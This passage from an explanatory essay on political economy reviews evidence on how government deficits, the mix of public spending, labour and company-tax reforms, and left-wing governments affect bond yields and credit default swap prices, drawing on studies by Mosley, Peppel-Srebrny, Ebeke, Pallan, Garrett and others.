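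Governments also respond to yields. If high borrowing costs lead a finance minister to cut the deficit, high yields will tend to accompany small deficits, and the estimated effect of deficits on yields will again be too low. Using deficit forecasts doesn't fully solve this, because the minister also announces smaller deficits for the years ahead.

Another weakness of Mosley's estimates is that the monthly budget figures were interpolated from annual ones, whereas inflation and American yields change every month. If a deficit was 2% of GDP one year and 5% the next, straight-line interpolation makes it rise by a quarter of a percentage point each month. But investors may have learned of the whole increase on budget day, or known nothing about next year's deficit while the interpolated figure was already rising. This mismatch in timing blurs any reaction of yields to deficits and probably makes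 it look smaller. Interpolation also makes the data look more informative than they are, because the 2,700 rows contain at most 225 separate annual deficits. The contrast between 0.23 for inflation and 0.05 for the deficit therefore partly reflects how well each was measured.

The inflation coefficient in Peppel-Srebrny's main model leaves out much of inflation's influence on yields. The model holds the short-term interest rate fixed, and central banks raise that rate when inflation rises, so much of the influence appears in the coefficient on the short-term rate (0.38) instead. With that rate held fixed, higher inflation goes with slightly lower yields, which doesn't mean that investors have stopped worrying about inflation.

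### Recent estimates of the price of borrowing

Most current estimates come from the United States, where long-range budget forecasts go back decades. In *Revisiting the Interest Rate Effects of Federal Debt*, Plante, Richter and Zubairy (2025) showed that the standard method had become less reliable because debt has followed a strong trend over the past 20 years. Two series that both trend can appear related when neither affects the other. They therefore compared changes in debt with changes in the interest rate investors expect on five-year bonds five years from now, which a current slump or boom should affect less. An increase in debt of 1% of GDP raises this rate by about 0.03 percentage points, according to the NBER summary *Revisiting the Relationship Between Interest Rates and Government Borrowing*.

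*The Causal Effect of Debt on Interest Rates* (2026), a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, used a natural experiment in which investors came to expect a stimulus funded by borrowing. It found that the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy, rose by 0.01 to 0.02 points. The term premium, the extra yield for holding a ten-year bond instead of a series of short ones, rose by 0.02 to 0.03 points, for a total of 0.03 to 0.05. Kay and Ehrlich, whose work Davis and Derr review, used the results of parliamentary elections and coalition talks to predict future debt, and estimated a rise of 0.056 points.

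| Estimate | Data | Extra yield for debt of 1% of GDP | Extra yield for a deficit of 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosley | 15 democracies, actual deficits, 1981–1995 | – | 0.05 |
| Peppel-Srebrny | 31 economies, actual deficits, 1990–2014 | – | 0.03 |
| Peppel-Srebrny | EU countries, forecasts, 1998–2014 | – | 0.13 |
| Plante and colleagues | United States, forecasts, 1976–2025 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
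| Older American studies | United States, forecasts | 0.03–0.04 | 0.20–0.30 |
| *The Causal Effect of Debt on Interest Rates* | United States, natural experiment | 0.03–0.05 | – |

The deficit figures for the American studies come from Davis and Derr's review. They are several times larger than the debt figures because a government that runs a larger deficit this year will probably run one next year too. An effect of 0.16 points would be consistent with investors expecting a deficit larger by 1% of GDP to eventually add about 5% of GDP to the debt.

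These estimates imply a stronger constraint on borrowing than Mosley's regression does. For the deficit increase of 2% of GDP used in the first section, Mosley's coefficient implies a premium of 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.32 for the recent American estimate and 0.6 for the top of the older range. None of these premiums would by itself stop a determined government from borrowing more.

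Even small rises in yields add a good deal to the cost of new debt, because the higher yield eventually applies to old debt too. If a government with debt of 100% of GDP and a yield of 4% borrows another 1% of GDP, it pays 0.04% of GDP a year in interest on the new bonds. The new borrowing also raises its yield by 0.03 percentage points, which costs it another 0.03% of GDP a year once it has refinanced its old bonds. The total cost is therefore about 7% of the new borrowing each year. Governments also get less help from growth than they did in the 2010s. According to *Progress and peril* (2026), a report by the Bank for International Settlements, bond yields now exceed the growth of GDP in cash terms in many countries. Those governments have to run budget surpluses before interest, or at least much smaller deficits, to keep debt from rising as a share of GDP.

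American estimates may not carry over directly to smaller countries. The United States borrows so much that its deficits can absorb enough of the world's savings to raise interest rates everywhere. The rise in the neutral rate probably reflects this competition for savings, and because it affects all governments, it isn't a premium on one government's debt. A small country's deficit barely affects the world's supply of savings, but investors may worry more about whether the country will repay.

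### Who lends, and in what conditions

In the 19 rich countries that Davis and Derr study, average government debt rose from 58% of GDP in 2007 to 90% in 2023. If each extra 1% of GDP in debt raises yields by 0.03 percentage points, that increase should have added about one percentage point to yields. But outside a few troubled euro members, yields did not jump after 2008, and they stayed low until inflation surged after the pandemic. Japan has the highest debt in the group and the lowest yields.

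Davis and Derr's explanation depends on whether the money comes from home or abroad. After 2008 and again in 2020, households and firms saved more as governments borrowed more, so most countries as a whole did not need to borrow much more from abroad. To test this, they allowed the effect of debt to vary with a country's balance with the rest of the world. Borrowing financed from a country's own savings raises yields by roughly half as much as borrowing financed from abroad. The effect is also about half as large in countries that are net creditors to the rest of the world, such as Japan. However, international forecasts run only two years ahead, so recessions may still bias these estimates downwards.

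Central banks also bought government bonds on a huge scale after 2008 and in 2020, often just as deficits jumped, which kept yields lower than they might have been with private investors alone. A regression on those years could therefore make investors look tolerant of deficits when the central bank was absorbing much of the debt. Mosley's data end well before these programmes. Peppel-Srebrny's data run to 2014, and the model removes any effect the purchases had on all countries' yields equally, but not any extra help they gave particular governments.

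The BIS's *High public debt and shifting financial markets* (2026) reports that domestic central banks' share of government bonds in rich countries fell from 27% to 17% between 2022 and 2025. Private investors have had to hold more. Estimates of how much government borrowing raises yields may therefore be too low for today if they average over the years of heavy central bank buying. American evidence suggests that the effect changes over time. Furceri, Goncalves and Li (2025) added 20 years of data to an influential earlier study and found a similar average effect, but one that had been close to zero around 2000 and had risen since. Central bank purchases can't explain the low point, because they began years later.

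The BIS doesn't give a single figure for how much yields rise with debt, because it thinks there isn't one. Its simple model sets out the reason:

borrowing rate = base rate − effect of easy market conditions + slope × debt (% of GDP).

In calm markets, banks and funds have spare capital, so the government's borrowing rate is lower at any level of debt and rises slowly as debt grows. When banks and funds are short of capital or struggling to borrow, the rate is higher and rises faster with debt, even though the government's budget hasn't changed. A deficit that raises the rate by 0.1 points in a calm year might raise it by several times that in a bad one.

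To isolate changes in how investors see public finances, the BIS looks for episodes in which government yields rise while yields on very safe company bonds fall, because news about inflation or central bank policy would normally move both in the same direction. A typical shock of this kind (one standard deviation) raises ten-year government yields by about 0.3 percentage points. By the American estimates, new debt of 10% of GDP would have the same effect. These shocks can also follow a downgrade to growth forecasts or a change in global investor mood, without any new policy.

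Falling bond prices can also force sales that push prices down further. In 2022, British government bonds fell sharply after a fiscal announcement, and pension funds using borrowed money had to sell bonds to meet demands for cash. According to research cited by the BIS, these forced sales accounted for roughly half of the fall. Treating the whole fall as investors' reaction to the policy would therefore make that reaction look about twice as large as it was.

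### Mosley's results on how governments spend

Mosley's second set of models added measures of how governments tax and spend. The table shows how much higher or lower the yield is when each measure rises by one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average.

| Measure | Change in yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Government size | +0.23 |
| Tax revenue | +0.32 |
| Government consumption | +0.45 |
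| Public investment | −0.50 |
| Transfers, health spending, public wages, corporate tax | No reliable effect |

Government consumption is state spending on running services, such as staff and supplies, while public investment is spending on lasting assets such as roads. Both have non-trivial effects on bond yields. The coefficients in Mosley's first models imply that a typical difference in government consumption raises yields as much as a deficit larger by 9% of GDP, or inflation about two points higher.

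Mosley described the constraint as "not quite so narrow, and not quite so strong". The effects of government consumption and investment are consistent with a less narrow constraint, and the small effect of deficits is consistent with a weaker one. The investment effect is surprisingly large, given that only nine of the 38 managers interviewed said they considered how governments spend. Judging by the regressions alone, public investment would rank among the things investors care about most.

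There are several reasons to be cautious about this table. Pay is a large part of government consumption, so it is odd that Mosley found a strong effect for consumption but no detectable effect for public wages. The data, which are also annual for these budget items, may have been too thin to reveal some effects. Differences between countries could also create a misleading link between spending and yields. For example, a country with a long record of low inflation might happen to build a lot of railways, and its low yields would then make railway spending appear to reduce yields.

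### Borrowing to invest and borrowing to spend

Peppel-Srebrny tested the same division with a design that deals with this last problem. It splits the budget balance before interest into three parts:

deficit = current spending + investment − revenue.

Current spending here includes benefits and public employees' pay. If a model includes only the total deficit, £1 billion has the same estimated effect on yields whether it pays for pensions, bridges or a tax cut. Estimating a separate coefficient for each part of the deficit shows that the effects differ.

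The model also gives each country and each year its own baseline yield. The result therefore cannot come from permanent differences between countries, such as Japan's low yields, or from the worldwide fall in yields since the 1990s. The estimates depend on whether, when a country's spending rises, its yield rises relative to its own normal level and to other countries in the same year. The model also controls for growth, inflation, short-term interest rates, euro membership and the jump in troubled countries' yields in 2011 and 2012.

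To deal with reverse causation, Peppel-Srebrny used forecasts and instrumental variables. The second method predicts this year's spending from spending in the previous two years, then relates yields only to the predicted part. This helps because a rise in yields this year can make a government cancel a planned road but can't change what it built last year. The method works if past spending affects today's yield only through today's spending. That is doubtful when yields stay high for years, because they may have already reduced investment two years ago.

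The table shows the main estimates of how much the yield changes, in percentage points, when each item rises by 1% of GDP and the rest of the budget stays the same. For the two kinds of spending, this means the government borrows to pay for the increase. An asterisk marks estimates that chance could easily explain.

| Version of the model | Current spending | Investment | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
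| Main model | +0.04 | −0.26 | +0.02* |
| Forecasts | +0.09 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Instrumental variables | +0.11 | −0.22 | −0.01* |
| Years before 2008 | +0.07 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Main model with debt added | +0.02* | −0.14 | +0.01* |
| Countries while outside the euro | +0.04 | −0.14 | +0.02* |
| Euro members | +0.03 | −0.56 | +0.07* |

Borrowing for current spending raises yields, while borrowing to invest appears to lower them. In each of the first three rows of the table, moving 1% of GDP from investment to benefits without changing the deficit raises a government's yield by about 0.3 percentage points. Peppel-Srebrny concludes that investors on average expect public investment to help growth or earn a return.

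Peppel-Srebrny's negative coefficient is hard to reconcile with Beck-Friis's view that investors give little weight to investment until growth shows up in the data, because Peppel-Srebrny's models control for current growth. A minority of managers like the nine in Mosley's interviews might be enough to move the price, or the coefficient might have another cause.

Governments under pressure often cut investment first because, as Peppel-Srebrny notes, postponing a building project is politically easier than cutting pensions or pay. When a government loses investors' confidence, its yield rises and its investment falls, even if investors don't care how much it invests. The estimated effect of investment is largest for euro members (0.56) and for the years from 2008 (0.45), where this happened most, and much smaller for countries outside the euro. But the estimate is still 0.20 for the years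 before 2008, and using the previous year's spending instead of the current year's gives 0.18. Crisis cuts probably inflate the estimate but explain only part of it.

Germany shows why the result shouldn't be read as a general law. Its public investment was about half the French level as a share of GDP. Between 2009 and 2013 it cut its deficit from 3.2% of GDP to 0.1%, while the value of public assets such as roads and buildings shrank by 3.6% of national income. Yet its borrowing costs fell to a record low. Because the model gives each country its own baseline, it can't show whether Germany would have paid even less if it had invested more, or whether investors didn't care about public investment.

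The result for current spending depends on whether the model includes accumulated debt. When Peppel-Srebrny adds the debt ratio, the effect of current spending falls by more than half and is no longer reliable, while the effect of investment falls to 0.14 but remains. Peppel-Srebrny left debt out of the main model because it trends upwards over time, a problem that Plante and colleagues also stressed. But the change suggests that investors who seem to penalise current spending may mainly be reacting to the debt it creates.

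### How much choice this leaves governments

If the investment result is roughly right, investors respond to the make-up of spending as well as to totals, and the strictest version of the narrow constraint is wrong. It would also mean that, with debt at 100% of GDP, moving 1% of GDP from investment to benefits would eventually cost an extra 0.3% of GDP a year in interest. Governments have limited room to make such a shift, though, because public investment averages about 4% of GDP in Peppel-Srebrny's data and ranges from 2% to 7%, while current spending averages 37%.

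The regressions put everything in that 37%, including pensions, nurses, child benefit and the army, in one category, so they provide no evidence that investors prefer one to another. Mosley tested some finer categories and found no reliable effects for transfers, health or public wages. Ardagna, Caselli and Lane, in a study Peppel-Srebrny mentions, stated that changes in transfers, the public wage bill and business and labour taxes all mattered for yields, but did not report the estimates. The available evidence therefore supports only one broad market constraint on the composition of spending, which concerns the split between investment and everything else. It doesn't show that investors have preferences about most of the choices that divide political parties.

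Even the line between investment and current spending follows accounting rules more than economic effects. A school building counts as investment, while its teachers' salaries count as current spending. The BIS recommends protecting spending on infrastructure, education and innovation because it can raise growth, and warns that indiscriminate cuts to public investment can leave public finances worse off. If investors reward spending that helps growth, a good training programme should count in a government's favour, but Peppel-Srebrny's figures can't show whether it does.

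The evidence on the size of government is harder to reconcile with the claim that the constraint is narrow. If the claim is right, the tax-funded pension plan from the first section should leave the yield unchanged. We can check this by adding Peppel-Srebrny's coefficients on current spending and revenue. If pensions and taxes both rise by 2% of GDP, the yield changes by about zero in the forecast version of the model, as the narrow view predicts, and rises by 0.03 points in the version for the years before 2008. But it rises by 0.12 points in the main model and 0.19 in the instrumental-variable version, because in those versions higher revenue does little or nothing to reduce yields.

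Mosley's positive coefficients for government size and tax revenue also suggest that governments that tax and spend more pay somewhat higher interest rates. If the pension plan raised yields by 0.19 percentage points, the highest of these estimates, a government with debt of 100% of GDP would eventually pay about 0.2% of GDP a year in extra interest. That is about a tenth of the cost of the pensions themselves, so the government could still afford them if voters wanted them.

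## Whether markets react when labour law or company tax changes

Annual budget figures can't show how investors respond to a law that makes it easier to dismiss workers, because such a law may leave spending and revenue unchanged. Researchers often measure this response with an event study, which compares how prices move around an announcement with how they normally move. Mosley and two co-authors applied this method to dozens of labour and tax reforms and found little consistent reaction. Other researchers have found that such reforms do affect what governments pay to borrow.

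### How an event study works

Suppose a government announces a labour reform, and its spread rises by 4 basis points over the next five trading days. A researcher looks at the previous 60 to 120 trading days and finds that the spread usually rises when share prices fall. Shares fell that week by enough to explain 3 of the 4 basis points. The remaining 1 is the abnormal change:

abnormal change = actual change − change predicted by the normal pattern.

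Whether a change of 1 basis point means anything depends on how much the spread moves for no clear reason. If unexplained daily moves are typically 2 basis points, they add up to about 4.5 over five days (2 × √5), so a change of 1 could easily be chance. A longer window gives slow investors time to react, and the American think tank Third Way argues that responses to fiscal policy often unfold over weeks and months. But a longer window also captures more unrelated news. For example, Funcas' *Prolonged Volatility and Bond Markets* (2025) attributes the large swings in yields in spring 2025 to both Germany's announcement that it would borrow to invest and changes in US trade policy.

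Anticipation is a harder problem. If investors already expect a reform, much of its effect is in the price before the announcement:

move on the day = full effect × (1 − probability investors already gave the reform).

If investors are already 90% sure of a reform that would add 20 basis points to the yield, the yield rises by only 2 on the day the reform is confirmed. Gómez-Cram and Olbert, in *Measuring the Expected Effects of the Global Tax Reform*, corrected for this when they studied the 2021 international deal on company tax. From share and option prices, they estimated that investors had given the deal a 31% chance before the main announcement. The correction raised their estimate of American shareholders' losses from $76.6 billion to $112.6 billion. For most labour laws, researchers have no comparable way to estimate the odds.

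If investors anticipate a policy, a study that looks only at the date it was agreed can wrongly suggest that they don't care about it. De Jong (2018), in *The effect of fiscal announcements on interest spreads*, identified 144 announcements about the Dutch budget in more than 10,000 news articles from September 2008 to December 2014. Of these, 61 concerned changes to the government's budget target, mostly during talks on six deficit-cutting packages. An announcement that made a smaller deficit more likely lowered the spread of Dutch over German bonds by 1.2 to 1.7 basis points. The whole effect came during the negotiations, and the final agreements had no detectable effect.

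The effects of individual announcements are small, but their total is plausible. With 30 hopeful announcements about the target and 15 discouraging ones, the net effect was a fall of roughly 0.18 to 0.26 percentage points. The six packages were worth about 8% of GDP, which implies a fall of 0.02 to 0.03 points for each 1% of GDP, close to the lowest estimates in the previous section.

### The 47 reforms

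In *Moving markets?*, Mosley, Paniagua and Wibbels (2020) used daily data from 37 countries between 2004 and 2012 to study the 47 most significant reforms of company tax and labour regulation. They measured investors' reactions by the price of credit default swaps (CDS), contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. At a price of 100 basis points, insuring $10 million of a government's debt costs $100,000 a year.

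The study measured policy changes with two indices from the Economist Intelligence Unit, one for labour markets and one for company tax. It classes 17 reforms as pro-market and 28 as anti-market, and about two thirds of them concern labour. The reforms include a new flat company tax in Mexico and a French increase in company, wealth and gift taxes, but also a change to annual leave in Greece and rules on skills training in Malaysia. Investors could reasonably ignore the last two even if they cared a lot about labour law.

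Mosley and colleagues labelled 20 of the reforms unexpected. The labels seem to depend mainly on whether a reform went against the governing party's usual leanings. Anti-market reforms count as unexpected under conservative-led governments in France, Germany and Mexico, but not under left-wing ones in Argentina and Brazil. A reform can therefore be labelled unexpected even if investors have known about it for months. They labelled a German company tax reform of July 2007 unexpected, even though the lower house of parliament had passed it in May. They also classified it as anti-market, although it cut the tax rate from 25% to 15% as well as limiting deductions. If investors saw the reform as good news for business, classifying it as anti-market would hide a consistent reaction.

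The table shows how many reforms coincided with an abnormal CDS move that was statistically significant at the 5% level, using a 15-day window. The counts are whole numbers worked out from the published percentages.

| Period used to define normal moves | Pro-market: price rose | Pro-market: price fell | Anti-market: price rose | Anti-market: price fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
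| 90 days | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 120 days | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The price of insurance fell after anti-market reforms about as often as it rose, whereas it would mostly have risen if investors disliked them. Still, the table has between 7 and 13 large moves among 28 reforms, far more than the one to three that chance alone should produce. Investors may have reacted strongly but in different directions, or other news may have moved prices, especially during the financial crisis.

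The results also change with the number of days measured. Around company tax changes that were bad for business, the price of insurance fell by about 0.6% a day in a five-day window, but rose by about 1.1% a day in a 15-day version limited to 17 countries. Most other versions show no reliable effect.

However, one of the study's checks, which left out the years 2007 to 2010, found that the price of insurance fell by about 1% a day around pro-market reforms, or roughly 14% over 15 days. That suggests investors may reward such reforms in calmer times. But only ten of the pro-market reforms on the list date from outside those years, and only one of these concerns company tax, a German change of December 2006. At its lowest, the price of German insurance was 2 basis points, and a 14% fall from there would have been less than 0.3 of a basis point.

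CDS prices also mainly measure default risk, which the fund managers in Mosley's study largely dismissed for rich democracies. A labour law that changed expected inflation could therefore move a rich country's bond yield without changing its CDS price much.

### Why investors might not know which way to trade

Mosley and colleagues expected to find little reaction, because the model of the economy that most financial professionals use gives no clear prediction for these reforms. In simple form, its three equations are:

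output gap = other demand − a × (interest rate − expected inflation)

inflation = expected inflation + b × output gap

interest rate = normal rate + c × (inflation − target)

The output gap is the difference between what people want to buy and what the economy can produce without extra inflation. The letters a, b and c stand for positive numbers. If the government borrows more to spend, demand rises, the gap widens, inflation goes up and the central bank raises interest rates. Every investor who uses the model can see that this is bad for bonds.

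The effect of a law that makes dismissal easier on inflation and interest rates is much less clear. Firms might hire more people and so raise what the economy can produce by, say, 1%. If demand rises by only 0.5%, it falls relative to what the economy can produce, and inflation and interest rates fall. If firms start investing at once and demand rises by 1.5%, inflation and interest rates rise. Workers who fear for their jobs might also save more, which would reduce demand. The model doesn't determine which of these happens, so two investors who both know the law in detail can make opposite trades.

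This explanation differs from Mosley's earlier argument that investors could form a view of such policies but don't find it worth the cost. Both can be true, since investors have little reason to pay to learn about a law if they don't know what it means for prices. If the cost of information is the obstacle, investors who receive a free and complete description of a reform should mostly agree on how yields will respond, but if they lack a shared view, they should still disagree. Trading could also help to separate the explanations, because investors who disagree have a reason to trade with one another, while investors who ignore the reform don't.

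The evidence slightly suggests that markets pay little attention to changes in labour law or company tax. Mosley and colleagues found no reliable change in how much CDS prices fluctuated around the reforms, though their estimates were imprecise. In *Daily Judgement*, Breen, McMenamin and colleagues ran a broader test. They hand-coded 3,901 paragraphs from the *Financial Times* to train software to recognise news about economic policy and about the contest for political power. They compared the volatility of each kind of news about Britain from 1986 to 2012 with the volatility of the spread between British and American bonds. This method can detect a reaction even if investors disagree about whether the news is good or bad.

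The spread moved with news about political competition. It did not move reliably with news about microeconomic policy, which is consistent with investors paying little attention to it, but it did not move reliably with news about macroeconomic policy either, which investors supposedly follow closely. This may be partly because investors had anticipated the macroeconomic news. The link between macroeconomic news and the spread was 6.5% stronger than average on days when the Bank of England surprised investors, and 1.8% weaker on days when it did what they expected.

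Breen and colleagues make a good case that investors follow politics between elections, but the figures don't show that investors follow it more closely than economic policy. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, the daily link averaged 0.043 for political news and 0.045 for macroeconomic policy news.

### Labour reforms over several years

The strongest claim that investors reward labour reform comes from *Who Dares, Wins* (Ebeke 2017), an International Monetary Fund working paper. It uses annual yields for 25 mostly rich countries from 1985 to 2015. Ebeke counted a reform when a country's score on an OECD index of job protection for regular workers fell unusually far in one year. This kind of reform has no obvious direct cost to the budget, so its effect on yields is easier to separate from the effect of deficits.

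The method measures the change in yield from the year before a reform to each of the next five years, then compares it with the equivalent changes where there was no reform. The table gives the estimated effect in percentage points. An asterisk marks estimates that are not reliably different from zero at the 5% level.

| Years after the reform | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
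| Main estimate | +0.5* | −0.2* | −0.4* | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Adjusted for which countries tend to reform | +0.3 | −1.6 | −1.3 | −0.9 | −2.1 | −2.4 |
| Reform during weak growth | +1.1 | +1.5* | +1.3* | −0.4* | −0.2* | −0.2* |
| Reform during strong growth | −0.5* | −3.5 | −3.6 | −2.0* | −3.5 | −3.3 |

The first row is consistent with the event study, which covers only the weeks around a reform, because yields show no clear change for about three years and then fall. If investors had been confident that the reform would make the debt safer, long-term yields should have fallen at once. The delay suggests that investors waited to see whether the reform survived, or reacted to later improvements in growth and the budget. If they reacted to growth and the budget, the reform affected yields through the same short list of indicators that Mosley's fund managers described.

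The lower rows suggest that market reactions depend on conditions. Yields also rose by 1.3 points in the year of the reform in countries with many recent strikes. If these differences are real, an average over many reforms could hide fairly consistent reactions within booms or slumps.

However, the estimates are suspiciously large. By Mosley's coefficient from the previous section, a government would have to cut its deficit by 28% of GDP to get a fall of 1.4 points. Even by the recent American estimate, it would have to cut the deficit by about 9% of GDP. Some of the fall probably reflects recovery from crises. Spain made dismissal easier in early 2012, and its yields fell steeply after the European Central Bank promised that summer to do whatever it took to preserve the euro. Ebeke adjusts for worldwide changes, but this can't remove the effect of a recovery in a few troubled countries.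 The falls were also concentrated in countries that already had high borrowing costs, as we would expect if yields were simply coming down after a panic.

In countries with debt above 60% of GDP that combined a reform of dismissal law with fiscal stimulus, the estimated effect changes from +3.5 points after two years to −4.3 after five. The reform is unlikely to have caused both.

### Company tax and expected revenue

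Company tax gives a clearer test of what bond investors care about, because a higher tax takes money from shareholders but may leave the government better able to repay its debt. Bond investors might welcome the tax if they care about revenue, but would dislike it if they simply favoured business-friendly policies.

The 2021 deal allows a comparison between countries that stood to gain revenue and countries that stood to lose it. More than 130 governments agreed to a minimum tax rate of 15% on most multinationals, and to let countries where the largest companies have customers tax a share of those companies' profits. Countries that attract foreign profits with low taxes were likely to lose some of that business. Gómez-Cram and Olbert measured this exposure by dividing the revenue that multinationals report in a country by what its households spend. In Luxembourg and Singapore, reported revenue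 is about 3.5 times household spending, far more than local customers could account for. Using daily CDS prices for 87 countries, they found that insurance against government default became more expensive in more exposed countries on the days of major announcements, but not on other days.

The size of this effect is doubtful. Gómez-Cram and Olbert report an extra rise of 28 basis points for a typical difference in exposure, which would have raised Hong Kong's price by 63%. But they define the outcome as a percentage change, and their chart shows average changes of about 1% or less even for the most exposed countries. If the 28 basis points are a change of 0.28%, Hong Kong's price rose by only about 0.1 basis points. The direction of the effect supports the idea that investors follow expected revenue, though the exposed countries also risked losing jobs and fees.

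In *Sovereign Spreads and Corporate Taxation*, Pallan (2022) separated changes in the tax rate from changes in the tax base, the profits the rate applies to. A government can widen the base by closing loopholes, without raising the rate. The next table shows how daily spreads moved when governments announced each kind of change. Pallan gives the effects in percentage points, but they must be basis points, because the average spread in the emerging markets studied was only 3.3 percentage points. Asterisks again mark unreliable estimates.

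| Announcement | Emerging markets (basis points) | Advanced economies (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wider tax base | −6.6 | −5.5* |
| Narrower tax base | +1.2* | +0.3* |
| Higher tax rate | −0.6* | −3.6 |
| Lower tax rate | +14.8 | −0.5* |

All four effects that are reliable, or nearly as large, have the sign that would be expected if markets were responding to government revenue. Cutting the company tax rate in an emerging market raised the spread, even though the cut benefited business, and raising the rate in a rich country lowered the spread slightly. But the emerging-market results come from only five countries.

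Pallan also compared annual figures for 25 countries from 1991 to 2017. A wider company tax base was associated with lower spreads in emerging markets whose average credit rating was 11 or below on a 21-point scale. Across all emerging markets, the estimated effect was close to zero. A government that investors already doubt seems to gain most from showing that it can collect more tax.

These findings are compatible with the lack of a systematic reaction to the 47 reforms, because the expected effects are small. In Pallan's data, company tax brings in a little under 3% of GDP. A reform that changed this revenue by a tenth would change the deficit by about 0.3% of GDP. The previous section's estimates of 0.05 to 0.16 points per 1% of GDP imply that yields would then change by 1 to 5 basis points. For all the reforms together, Mosley and colleagues estimated an average abnormal change of 0.1%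 in CDS prices over 15 days, with a margin of error of nearly 5% either way. On a contract that costs 100 basis points, that margin is about 5 basis points, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the change in revenue would justify.

The study would have detected a large penalty. If investors routinely charged an extra percentage point for an anti-market reform, a contract at 100 basis points would double in price. The study is therefore good evidence against a strong and broad constraint on the kinds of reform that governments passed, but weak evidence about whether investors charge small premiums.

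Expected revenue doesn't explain every market reaction. In Pallan's data, spreads in emerging markets rose by about 22 basis points when governments announced higher personal taxes, even though these should have raised revenue. Governments may have announced the increases when their finances were already in trouble, or investors may have doubted that voters would accept them. And if even part of Ebeke's long-run effect is real, a labour reform with no direct effect on the budget can eventually lower yields. But on this evidence, a government that wants to tax companies more has little reason to fear its bondholders, provided they believe it will collect the money.

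## Whether left-wing governments pay more, and whether they still govern differently

Labour law and company tax are among the policies that divide left from right most sharply. An investor with no firm view of any single labour law may still treat the election of a left-wing government as a sign of larger deficits and higher inflation to come. That investor would charge the government more to borrow because of its party, before it had passed any laws.

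Researchers have studied whether left-wing governments pay higher yields, and whether they still adopt different policies from right-wing governments now that money can leave a country freely. A left-wing government may pay no premium because it has dropped its programme, so this section starts with the policies governments adopted.

### Left parties and unions in open economies

Writers who predicted convergence expected open markets to wear away party differences. Garrett (1995), in *Capital mobility, trade, and the domestic politics of economic policy*, tested this on 15 rich countries between 1967 and 1990. Garrett scored each country on "left-labour power". The party component combines experts' ratings of how left-wing each party is with its share of cabinet posts and parliamentary seats. The labour component covers union membership and how the unions are organised. Garrett measured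 openness by trade and capital mobility, and judged capital mobility from four kinds of legal restriction recorded by the International Monetary Fund. Finland in 1976 was about as closed as any case in the data. The United States traded a smaller share of its output than Finland but put few limits on capital, so it counted as more open.

The test relies on an interaction, a term that lets the effect of one thing depend on the level of another:

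fiscal expansion = a × left-labour power + b × openness + c × (left-labour power × openness) + other influences.

Garrett found that the link between left-labour power and fiscal expansion grew stronger as economies opened, the opposite of what the convergence writers expected. Suppose one more unit of left-labour power changes fiscal policy by a + c × openness. The convergence writers expected a pattern like the one produced when a is 1 and c is −0.2, where the effect is 1 in a closed economy and shrinks to zero once openness reaches 5.

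Along with this expansion, left-labour power was associated with higher interest rates and lower taxes on companies as openness increased. Garrett counted employers' social security contributions as company taxes. He doubted that the open markets of the 1980s had forced countries with strong left parties and unions to keep company taxes low, because these countries had always traded heavily and had chosen to tax capital lightly long before then.

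The higher interest rates show that these policies were costly in open economies, but they don't show that investors disliked the parties behind them. A government that borrows to fund an expansion should pay higher rates even if investors care only about deficits, and central banks may have raised their own rates to offset the expansion.

In a 1998 article, *Global Markets and National Politics*, Garrett reported that government spending had grown faster where capital could move most freely, and that interest rates had not been higher as a result. The earlier article examined policies and interest rates in countries where the left and the unions were strong, while this result concerned public spending in general. Both findings could be true if investors demand higher interest rates when governments borrow to spend, but not when taxes fund the spending. Countries may also have lifted their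 capital controls when their finances were already sound, which would make spending in open economies appear to raise interest rates less than it does.

### Why openness might lead governments to spend more

Garrett explains why party differences persist with the compensation argument, which the economist Dani Rodrik also developed in the 1990s. Foreign competition makes some jobs and wages less secure, especially those of less skilled workers, who then want more protection from the state. Left-wing parties have the strongest reason to provide it, because these workers are their core voters. But competition for capital and trade also makes spending harder for every government. Openness can therefore widen the gap between the parties even if it lowers spending on average.

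The main claim of Garrett's 1998 book is about how much left-wing and right-wing governments differ, but people often take him to have shown that globalisation makes governments bigger. Kwon and Pontusson (2010), in *Globalization, labour power and partisan politics revisited*, point out that most of the book's results show slightly lower spending where globalisation is greater, although the link is seldom reliable.

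Unions matter in this argument because governments want to be re-elected, and voters judge them on the economy. Garrett reasoned that broad, well-coordinated unions can hold back wage demands in return for social spending, so the spending does less economic damage. If unions are weak or divided, a left-wing government risks inflation by spending more, so it has less reason to try. Kwon and Pontusson doubt this part of the argument, since it isn't obvious why social spending funded by higher taxes should cause inflation. They suggest instead that strong unions make left-wing parties listen to workers who feel insecure.

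Torben Iversen and Thomas Cusack questioned whether openness creates the insecurity. They found that output, employment and wages were no more volatile in more open economies between 1970 and 1993, and attributed the insecurity mainly to the decline of industrial and farm jobs. Kwon and Pontusson replied that a national average can be steady while some groups of workers lose a great deal. A country that sheds textile jobs and adds banking jobs at the same rate has stable employment, but its textile workers may still want better unemployment insurance.

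### Whether the party gap lasted

Clark (2003) makes a more basic objection in *Capitalism, Not Globalism*, arguing that parties differed little in macroeconomic policy to begin with. In his view, politicians of every party use the economy to stay in office, and did so long before capital became mobile. Financial integration did not change the gap between parties, but it did affect which tools politicians use. They stimulate the economy through monetary policy before elections only if the exchange rate floats and the central bank is not independent. Otherwise, they use the budget.

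If Clark is right, the fact that left- and right-wing governments run similar deficits today is poor evidence that investors forced them to. But Clark's claim is about macroeconomic policy and outcomes, and a constraint on a narrow set of indicators still lets parties differ in how much they tax and spend.

Kwon and Pontusson tested whether left-wing and right-wing governments differed in social spending, which includes pensions, health care, unemployment insurance and family benefits. They used data on 16 rich countries from 1971 to 2002 and scored each cabinet from 0 (extreme right) to 1 (extreme left). Over the whole period, the party in power made no detectable difference. When they split the data by decade, they found no effect in the 1970s or after 1990, but a clear one in the 1980s. They then moved a ten-year window through the data one year at a time. The effect became reliable in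 the 1976–1985 window, began to fade as the windows took in the late 1980s, and had disappeared for good by the 1987–1996 window.

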